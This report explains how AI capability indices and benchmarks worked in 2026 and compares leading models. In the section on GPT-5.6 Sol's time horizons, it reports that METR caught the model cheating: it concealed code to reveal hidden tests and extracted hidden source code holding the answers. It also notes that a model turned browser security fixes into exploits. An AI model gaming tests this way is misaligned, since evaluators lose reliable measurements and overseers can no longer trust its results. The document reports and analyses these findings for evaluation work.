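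Companies usually know how to get the best from their own models and have less reason to work hard on a rival's, so scores in a launch announcement may reflect unequal effort even if nobody intended to mislead. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found changes to five measures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, at a level of reasoning OpenAI did not sell.

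OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That could explain small changes, but a ten-point fall needs a more specific explanation. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more sympathetic, because settings often change in the hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would at least let readers tell a correction from a more favourable test.

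### Standard set-ups and cost curves

A standard set-up prevents companies from choosing different rules for different models. It would need to fix the harness, tools, scoring rule and budget, and testers would have to publish the versions they used. It could still bring out some models' abilities better than others'. Publishing a second result with each developer's preferred settings, as ARC Prize now does, gives readers some idea of how much the standard set-up lowers a model's score.

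Testing models at a single budget still doesn't show how they perform with more or less money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost and connects the points for the same model at different levels of reasoning. If one model's line is above another's at every cost, that model is the better choice on that benchmark and harness. If the lines cross, the better choice depends on the user's budget.

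Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, at a cost of $3.26 and $1.99 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 for about $0.74. Someone who could spend only $1 per task would choose Sol, even though the other two scored higher.

A model's dollar cost can change even if the model stays the same. Argon's price included a 50% launch discount, without which it would cost $3.98 per task, more than Astra. Argon also produced 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. A limit on tokens would therefore favour Astra, while a limit on spending would favour Argon until the discount ended.

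## Can many tests be combined into one scale?

Because single benchmarks cover few abilities and saturate quickly, several organisations combine many results into one number per model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, rates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a common scale. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. All three clearly separate strong models from weak ones but often cannot show which of two leading models is ahead.

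### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Two students who both get half marks are not equally able if one of them sat a harder exam. Psychologists developed item response theory to deal with this problem. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, it separates a person's true ability from the difficulty of the test. Ho and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks, using this formula:

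expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.

For example, a hypothetical model with C = 150 has an expected score of 73% on a benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.1, because α × (C − D) is 1. If D is 160 instead, α × (C − D) is −1 and the expected score is 27%.

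The slope depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, so scores rise steeply once models reach that level. With α = 0.2, the same model would score 88% and 12%.

The formula also accounts for saturation. On a very easy benchmark with D = 100 and α = 0.1, the model would score 99.3%, and a model 10 points higher on the scale would score 99.8%. The leading models' positions therefore depend mainly on harder benchmarks.

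Ho and colleagues estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the scores rather than setting it in advance. Their software starts with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them and the slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because most models were never tested on most of the benchmarks.

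### Comparing models that never took the same test

The gaps in the data are less of a problem because models that took several benchmarks link models that took different ones. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 30 points more difficult. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 30 points more capable than the old one.

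In practice the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires results from several models. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Epoch AI has published some of the real scores used to calculate the index. The table shows a selection from three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, a mock version of the AIME competition, and the easier tiers of FrontierMath. A dash means the published data has no score.

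| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | – | 38% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (long reasoning) | 139.2 | – | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano (medium effort) | 139.2 | – | 74% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 70B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common here, but GPT-4 connects them through GSM8K and the mock AIME. The connection is weak because GPT-4's score of 1% on the mock AIME shows only that the test was much too hard for it. The full index links models more reliably because it has more benchmarks of middling difficulty.

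### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Adding 1,000 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave C − D, and therefore every predicted score, the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore have to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is, because the data cannot determine either.

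Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 points on the public index. Percentage differences between scores depend on where the zero is set, so the public scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

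Differences between scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves, because a 10-point gap is twice as large as a 5-point gap wherever the zero is. But small gaps are hard to interpret. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, one point changes a model's expected score by at most 2.5 percentage points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a one-point gap is less than four weeks of progress.

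A lead that small could disappear without either company doing anything, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. A model's score can change even if its own test results stay the same.

### Weaknesses in the index's data

Combining benchmarks does not remove their faults. Ho and colleagues took some scores from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and others from outside sources, which often use different harnesses for different models. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, whose results appear whether good or bad.

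There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far these models are behind closed ones.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale, although the method has no explicit weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. They also think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

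The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. These are also the benchmarks that best separate the leading models.

Google DeepMind paid for Ho and colleagues' paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. The ranked models include those of Google DeepMind's parent company. Epoch AI says the index is an independent product to which Epoch has full rights. The code is public, so outsiders can at least check the calculation.

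Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect these internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

### How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of tests on each model, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, and Sol scored 39.9%. With a weight of 10%, the benchmark accounted for about 1.9 of the 6 points.

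The next table compares that version's weights with those in version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists as current from November 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | professional work | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
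| GDP.pdf | reasoning about long documents | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | 15% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning about long texts | 5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | difficult academic questions | 10% | – |
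| HLE-Diamond | a newer set of such questions | – | 10% |
| CritPt | physics problems | 10% | 10% (harder set) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work on a computer | – | 15% |

About half of the weight moved to new or harder tests in roughly two months.

How much each test affects the index depends on more than its listed weight. Much of AA-Briefcase, for example, consists of comparing two models' work and choosing the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into a rating, much as Arena does with its votes, then converts the rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, and another 100 rating points add 5 percentage points to the score. Because the test's listed weight is 15%, that adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would add 1.5 points, even with the same weight.

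Three AI models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge these comparisons. All three come from companies whose models are in the ranking. Artificial Analysis divides the comparisons among them to reduce favouritism.

### When the index changes but the model does not

GPT-6 Astra stood at 61 points on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, because the newer version had harder tests.

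The order at the top can also change between versions of an index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 in first place and Astra second. By 9 September, on version 4.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two tied at 53. The firm replaced tests worth 15% of the index between those versions.

The tie also hides different strengths. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 was better at AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra was better at Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. Someone could reasonably put Fable 5.1 first if they cared mostly about long office projects, or Astra if they cared mostly about command-line work.

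Artificial Analysis published version 4.2 of its index the day after OpenAI began releasing Astra. It said it had been planning changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during recent launches. That is plausible, and it had good reasons to change the tests. GPQA Diamond, one of the tests, was saturated. The update also doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, which makes the index harder to game. Even so, a firm that picks new tests after seeing a new model's results may unintentionally favour tests that confirm its expectations. Announcing the contents of each version before the next major launch would avoid this problem.

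Frequent changes also make it hard to compare new models with old ones. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, found scores on version 5.0 for only 15 of the gallery's 110 models in early November. Epoch AI's method can keep using results from old benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis has to retest an old model before adding it to the new scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

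METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task, and the model may work much faster or slower. A five-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the model can run for five hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do everything a person can do in five hours, because the tasks are mostly about software.

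METR first times skilled people on each task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. But Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR measures it independently by timing people.

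Suppose a model has a time horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7. Its predicted chance of success is 50% on an 8-hour task, 67% on a 4-hour task and 80% on a 2-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 2 hours. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which is more useful than the 50% horizon for someone deciding what to delegate without checking the work.

The estimates are rough even for models well within the range of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. One model's estimate could be twice another's without a clear difference in ability.

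METR's current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 5 take people 16 hours or longer. Eight attempts at each of those 5 would give 40 results, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, so the 40 results would be much less informative than results from 40 different tasks. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

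Changing the test suite matters less for older models. When METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 models with the 1.1 suite, the new values mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. It did not recalculate them for another 19 models, partly because some were no longer available and others had been far behind the frontier when they came out.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

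In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

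| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest estimate assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, but it might have solved some of them honestly. The highest gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out avoids both problems, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model at this level. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

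METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Sol's rank can also change depending on which figure is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is probably right, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because extrapolating the trend would lead to the same conclusion even if Sol were the first model to break it.

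METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a narrower range of estimates.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

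### Do the scales agree?

Epoch AI's and METR's scales agree well about broad differences between models. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with published time horizons to find a formula for converting a capability score into a time horizon, then tested it on the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

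When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the gap between Sol's lowest and highest estimates, which comes from how cheating is treated, is worth about 23 points. That is almost as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released more than two years apart.

The choice of scale affects how fast progress appears. A gain of 14 points a year is a straight line on Epoch AI's chart, but by the same rule it corresponds to time horizons growing about sevenfold each year. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that nobody knows on which scale, if any, equal steps represent equal gains in true capability. It argues that benchmark scores may put models in roughly the right order but distort the distances between them.

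This objection hardly matters for deciding which model is ahead, because stretching the scale does not change the order. It matters more for claims that one model is twice as far ahead as another, or that progress is speeding up. A legal definition that covers every model within 10 points of the leader would also depend on the size of a point.

### Is capability one quantity?

All three measures give each model a single number. This makes sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from the same field with pairs from different fields. The median correlations were 0.68 and 0.79, so a model's score on one test was usually a good guide to its score on another, even in a different subject.

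Individual benchmarks also correlate strongly with the ECI, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96. This is partly circular, because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI warns, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because older children have larger feet and know more words, but shoe size would be little help in finding the 15-year-old with the largest vocabulary. Likewise, a high correlation across several years of AI models does not show that one number can rank the current leaders.

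In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model that did well on most benchmarks scored highly on it. This is evidence of a general capability, although the method required estimating missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look stronger.

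The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored highly on it if they were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude. The five with the lowest scores were all from OpenAI.

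Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked for scores that their formula predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can work out where a picture was taken, Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have an ECI of 139.2 in the earlier table, but GPT-5 nano scored 74% on the mock AIME and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58%.

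These differences were still visible in September 2026, but Fable 5's high score on FrontierMath suggests that Claude's weakness in mathematics had lessened.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one scale captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

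In a deep world, a model that leads on enough tests will probably lead on a new one too, but in a contingent world it may fail at anything its developer has not worked on. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, though they might spend the money even if skills transferred well between fields.

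Testing models on an unusual benchmark could help distinguish the two explanations. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a given model.

### What an average can hide

A model can be dangerously good in one field without having an outstanding overall score. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests, one of them in hacking. One model scores 50% on every test. Another scores 95% on hacking and 45% on the other nine tests. Both get an overall score of 50%, but the second is far more worrying to people who protect computer networks.

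Real indices have this weakness too. Only one of Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks, Cybench, is mainly a hacking test, and none measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Principal component analysis also cannot detect such abilities if no benchmark in the data tests for them.

Averages also hide weaknesses. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index, but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science, according to Raschka's breakdown. The ADeLe Team, which promotes an alternative way of evaluating AI, argues that average scores are useful for a specialised system that will do the kind of work it was tested on. People use general-purpose models for a much wider range of tasks, so a single average is a poor guide to a model's performance on any one of them.

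Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The mathematics and software engineering indices each use a subset of the general index's benchmarks and need at least two results per model. The cybersecurity index adds many hacking tests that the general index leaves out, and it can include a model with too few other results for a general score. It is more relevant than the general index to a regulator concerned about cyber attacks.

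## Which models led in late 2026, and by how much?

In late November 2026, no model led on every measure. The newest flagships from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) each came first on at least one, mostly by small margins. All three came out between 9 and 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which summarises the companies' announcements.

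The table compares them with slightly older models and with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most scores for version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, in a copy made around early November. The two scores of 62 are from late November, use a slightly revised version of the index, and come from thezvi's newsletter, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Arena scores cover 23 to 29 November and come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

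| Model | Epoch index, Sept. | Artificial Analysis 4.3, Sept. | Artificial Analysis 5, Nov. | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sept. | Arena, general | Arena, front-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tester* | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | developers | Anthropic | visitors' votes | visitors' votes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 62 | – | – | not in top 10 | 1761 |
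| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 62 (more at top setting) | 74.2% | – | 1502 | 1822 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 59.4 | – | – | 1527 | 1769 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 53 | 56.9 | 57.2% | 57.9% | not in top 10 | 1764 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58 | 58.4 | – | 66.4% | 1507 | 1820 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165 | 53 | 49.7 | 65.0% | – | 1502 | not in top 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 53 | 50.4 | – | – | 1520 | not in top 10 |
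| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 46.0 | – | – | 1483 | 1683 |

### Which leads are large enough to count

GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index is too small to show which model is more advanced. In an earlier edition of its scores, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an uncertainty range of 159.0 to 164.9, which is wider than the two-point lead. Two points is also about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

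On Artificial Analysis' index, a lead of less than about 3 points can come from how answers are graded. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new grading model and updated a test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is small enough to come from such a change. A model's reasoning effort setting can affect its score more than grading does. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 at low effort and 56.9 at maximum, a difference of about 14 points. Fable 5.2 led the index only at its maximum setting, and one setting lower it tied with the other leaders at 62.

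Fable 5.1's 7.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam is much too large to be luck, because the test has 2,500 questions and the standard error is about 1 point. But the lead depends heavily on who ran the test. The September figures are probably the developers' own, since Artificial Analysis runs its version of the exam without tools. Developers can choose their own search tools and harness, and a model that can search the web may find discussions of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

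Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so Opus 5.5's lead of 8.5 points over GPT-6 Astra amounts to five or six tasks. By a rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a lead would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant, so this one is suggestive at most. Both scores come from Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5 and so has a reason to favor it. Anthropic does not seem to have understated GPT-6 Astra's score, since its figure of 57.9% is within one task of the 59.1% that Artificial Analysis measured on the same benchmark. Its figure for Opus 5.5 still needs an independent check.

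Arena has enough votes to detect very small differences. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 25 points on the general board, and their margins of error do not overlap. Yet a lead of that size means voters would choose Carbon's answer in only about 54% of contests. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has 1503 points, one more than Fable 5.2. Most visitors' questions are probably too easy to show nine months of progress.

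New models' ratings also change a lot at first. An earlier edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had entered the front-end board, which compares models at building web pages, 23 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, after about 900 more votes, the lead was 2 points.

### Why the order changes

The clearest reversal in rankings is between two independent testers that both combine many practical tasks. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* had Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. Version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index has them in the opposite order, with Astra at 56.9, Sonnet at 54.2 and Argon at 50.4. The first and last models are about 6 points apart in both, which is more than grading noise would usually produce. The most likely reason is the choice of tasks. Vals AI concentrates on areas such as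 finance, software and healthcare, while a quarter of Artificial Analysis' index is science.

A new version of a single index can have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on version 4.3, but Astra led by 7 points on version 5.

Another way to choose tasks is by their commercial value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be worth their price, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

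People and AI graders may also reward different things. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very intelligent and good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but bad at working out what the user wanted. If so, it should do better on tests graded by AI models than in contests judged by people. No OpenAI model is in the top ten of Arena's general board, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

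Results deserve more weight when a company publishes them against its own interest. Anthropic's launch table showed Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of the company's own Fable 5.2, 53.9% to 51.4%, on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows.

Together, these measures support placing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a leading group, but not ranking them within it. Meta is close to this group. Its Muse Wonder shared third place on Arena's general board, and a larger version scored 49.7 on Artificial Analysis' index.

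### Reading a lag off an index

A gap in points is the difference between two models' scores on the same day. A lag in months is how long ago the leaders had the score that the trailing model has now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it this way:

lag = D − T

D is the trailing model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score.

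Epoch AI's scores allow the calculation for two Moonshot AI models, each the best open-weight model in the published data when it came out.

| Open-weight model | Released (D) | Epoch score | First closed model at that level (T) | Lag | Gap to the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months | 6.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.1 months | 6.1 points |

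Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap by the trend line's pace of progress. At 14 points a year, 6.1 points is 5.2 months, close to the 5.1 months for Kimi K2.6. The two methods can give different answers because the top score rises in jumps. In yaroslavvb's example from Artificial Analysis' index, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had just reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind even though the lag was short.

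How far a single model lags is very uncertain. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6's score between 148.4 and 159.3. At the low end, the model would be 8.4 months behind, and at the high end it would have been ahead of every closed model then available. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because many of the errors shift all the models' scores together.

Lags in months are easier to compare over time than gaps in points, because recalculating the scores can change the gaps but not the models' release dates. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and leading models at about 7 points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5 at the time. After later recalculations, o3 and GPT-5 are less than 3 points apart.

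### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, the top score would take about 7 months to rise 8 points. The lag was shorter partly because the top score was rising faster than usual, by 6.6 points between December 2025 and late April 2026.

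The next table compares this estimate with others, three of which come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is CAISI's British counterpart.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | open-weight models, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
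| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The lag rose from 3 months to 4 in the only two figures that use the same general measure. The longer lags come from narrower tests or a single model, so these figures do not show that the lag has doubled in a year.

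CAISI's estimate of an 8-month lag comes from testing one company's model, while Epoch AI's estimate of 4 months is an average over the best open-weight models available. CAISI's benchmarks were also harder for developers to prepare for. If developers of open-weight models do tune more heavily for public benchmarks, the true lag is probably longer than 4 months.

A model half a year behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

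Most of these estimates concern open-weight models. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but France's Mistral Large 4 is also open-weight, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, is closed.

Chinese models' distance from the frontier also varies with the kind of work. On Arena's front-end board, Qwen4-Max has 1752 points and GPT-6.2 Astra has 1761, a difference well within the margins of error. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, where Artificial Analysis rates them at 1856 and 1866, each give or take about 26. On version 5 of Artificial Analysis's full index, which no longer includes GDPval-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Opus 5.5, and GLM-5.3, which scores 31.7, is 27 points behind.

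Those 12 points are hard to convert into months. The first closed model known to have reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on version 5 is Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, about seven weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5 and other models from earlier in the summer have no version 5 score in LLMBase's copy, and one of them may have reached that score earlier, so the gap is at least about seven weeks.

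### What a 12-month rule would admit

Under the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule, a model that is 4 months behind when it is released qualifies for another 8 months, until the closed model that first matched it has been out for a year. In general:

months as a frontier model = 12 − lag at release

A model qualifies for 5 to 6 months if the lag is 6 to 7 months, and for 4 months if the lag is CAISI's figure of 8 months.

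As of early December 2026, the score to beat on Epoch AI's index is 153.5, set by Gemini 3 Pro. It will rise to 154.2 on 11 December, a year after GPT-5.2 Pro's release. Kimi K2.6, with 151.6, stopped qualifying on 18 November. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, also falls short with 152.6, so a model from a leading company can drop out within ten months. Meta's original Muse Spark, with 155.1, will still qualify after 11 December, but by less than a point.

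DeepSeek V4 qualified in May under both CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's own, but the two estimates now give different results. CAISI found the model level with GPT-5, which would mean it stopped qualifying in August 2026. DeepSeek reported that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would mean it qualifies until early 2027.

Newer Chinese models are more likely to qualify. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max would qualify until at least late February 2027 even if they were 8 months behind at release. GLM-5.3 came out in August. If it lagged by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks, it would qualify until early 2027, because high-risk capabilities alone are enough.

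Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, above an August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro (23.1) and below GLM-5.3. LLMBase's copy of the index has no version 5 scores for models released before March 2026, so Mistral Large 4 can't be compared with a year-old model on that version. A regulator that adopted this index would have to pay to retest old models whenever the tests changed.

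Far fewer of these models would qualify under a six-month rule. A model that was four months behind at release would qualify for only two months, and one that was eight months behind would never qualify.

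## How are unreleased and restricted models counted?

Public rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can buy or download. A company's most capable model may be internal, available only to chosen partners, or on sale with some of its abilities blocked. The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule compares a model with others in wide use, so even a very capable unreleased model never raises the standard that other models must meet.

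### Three models that outsiders could not test freely

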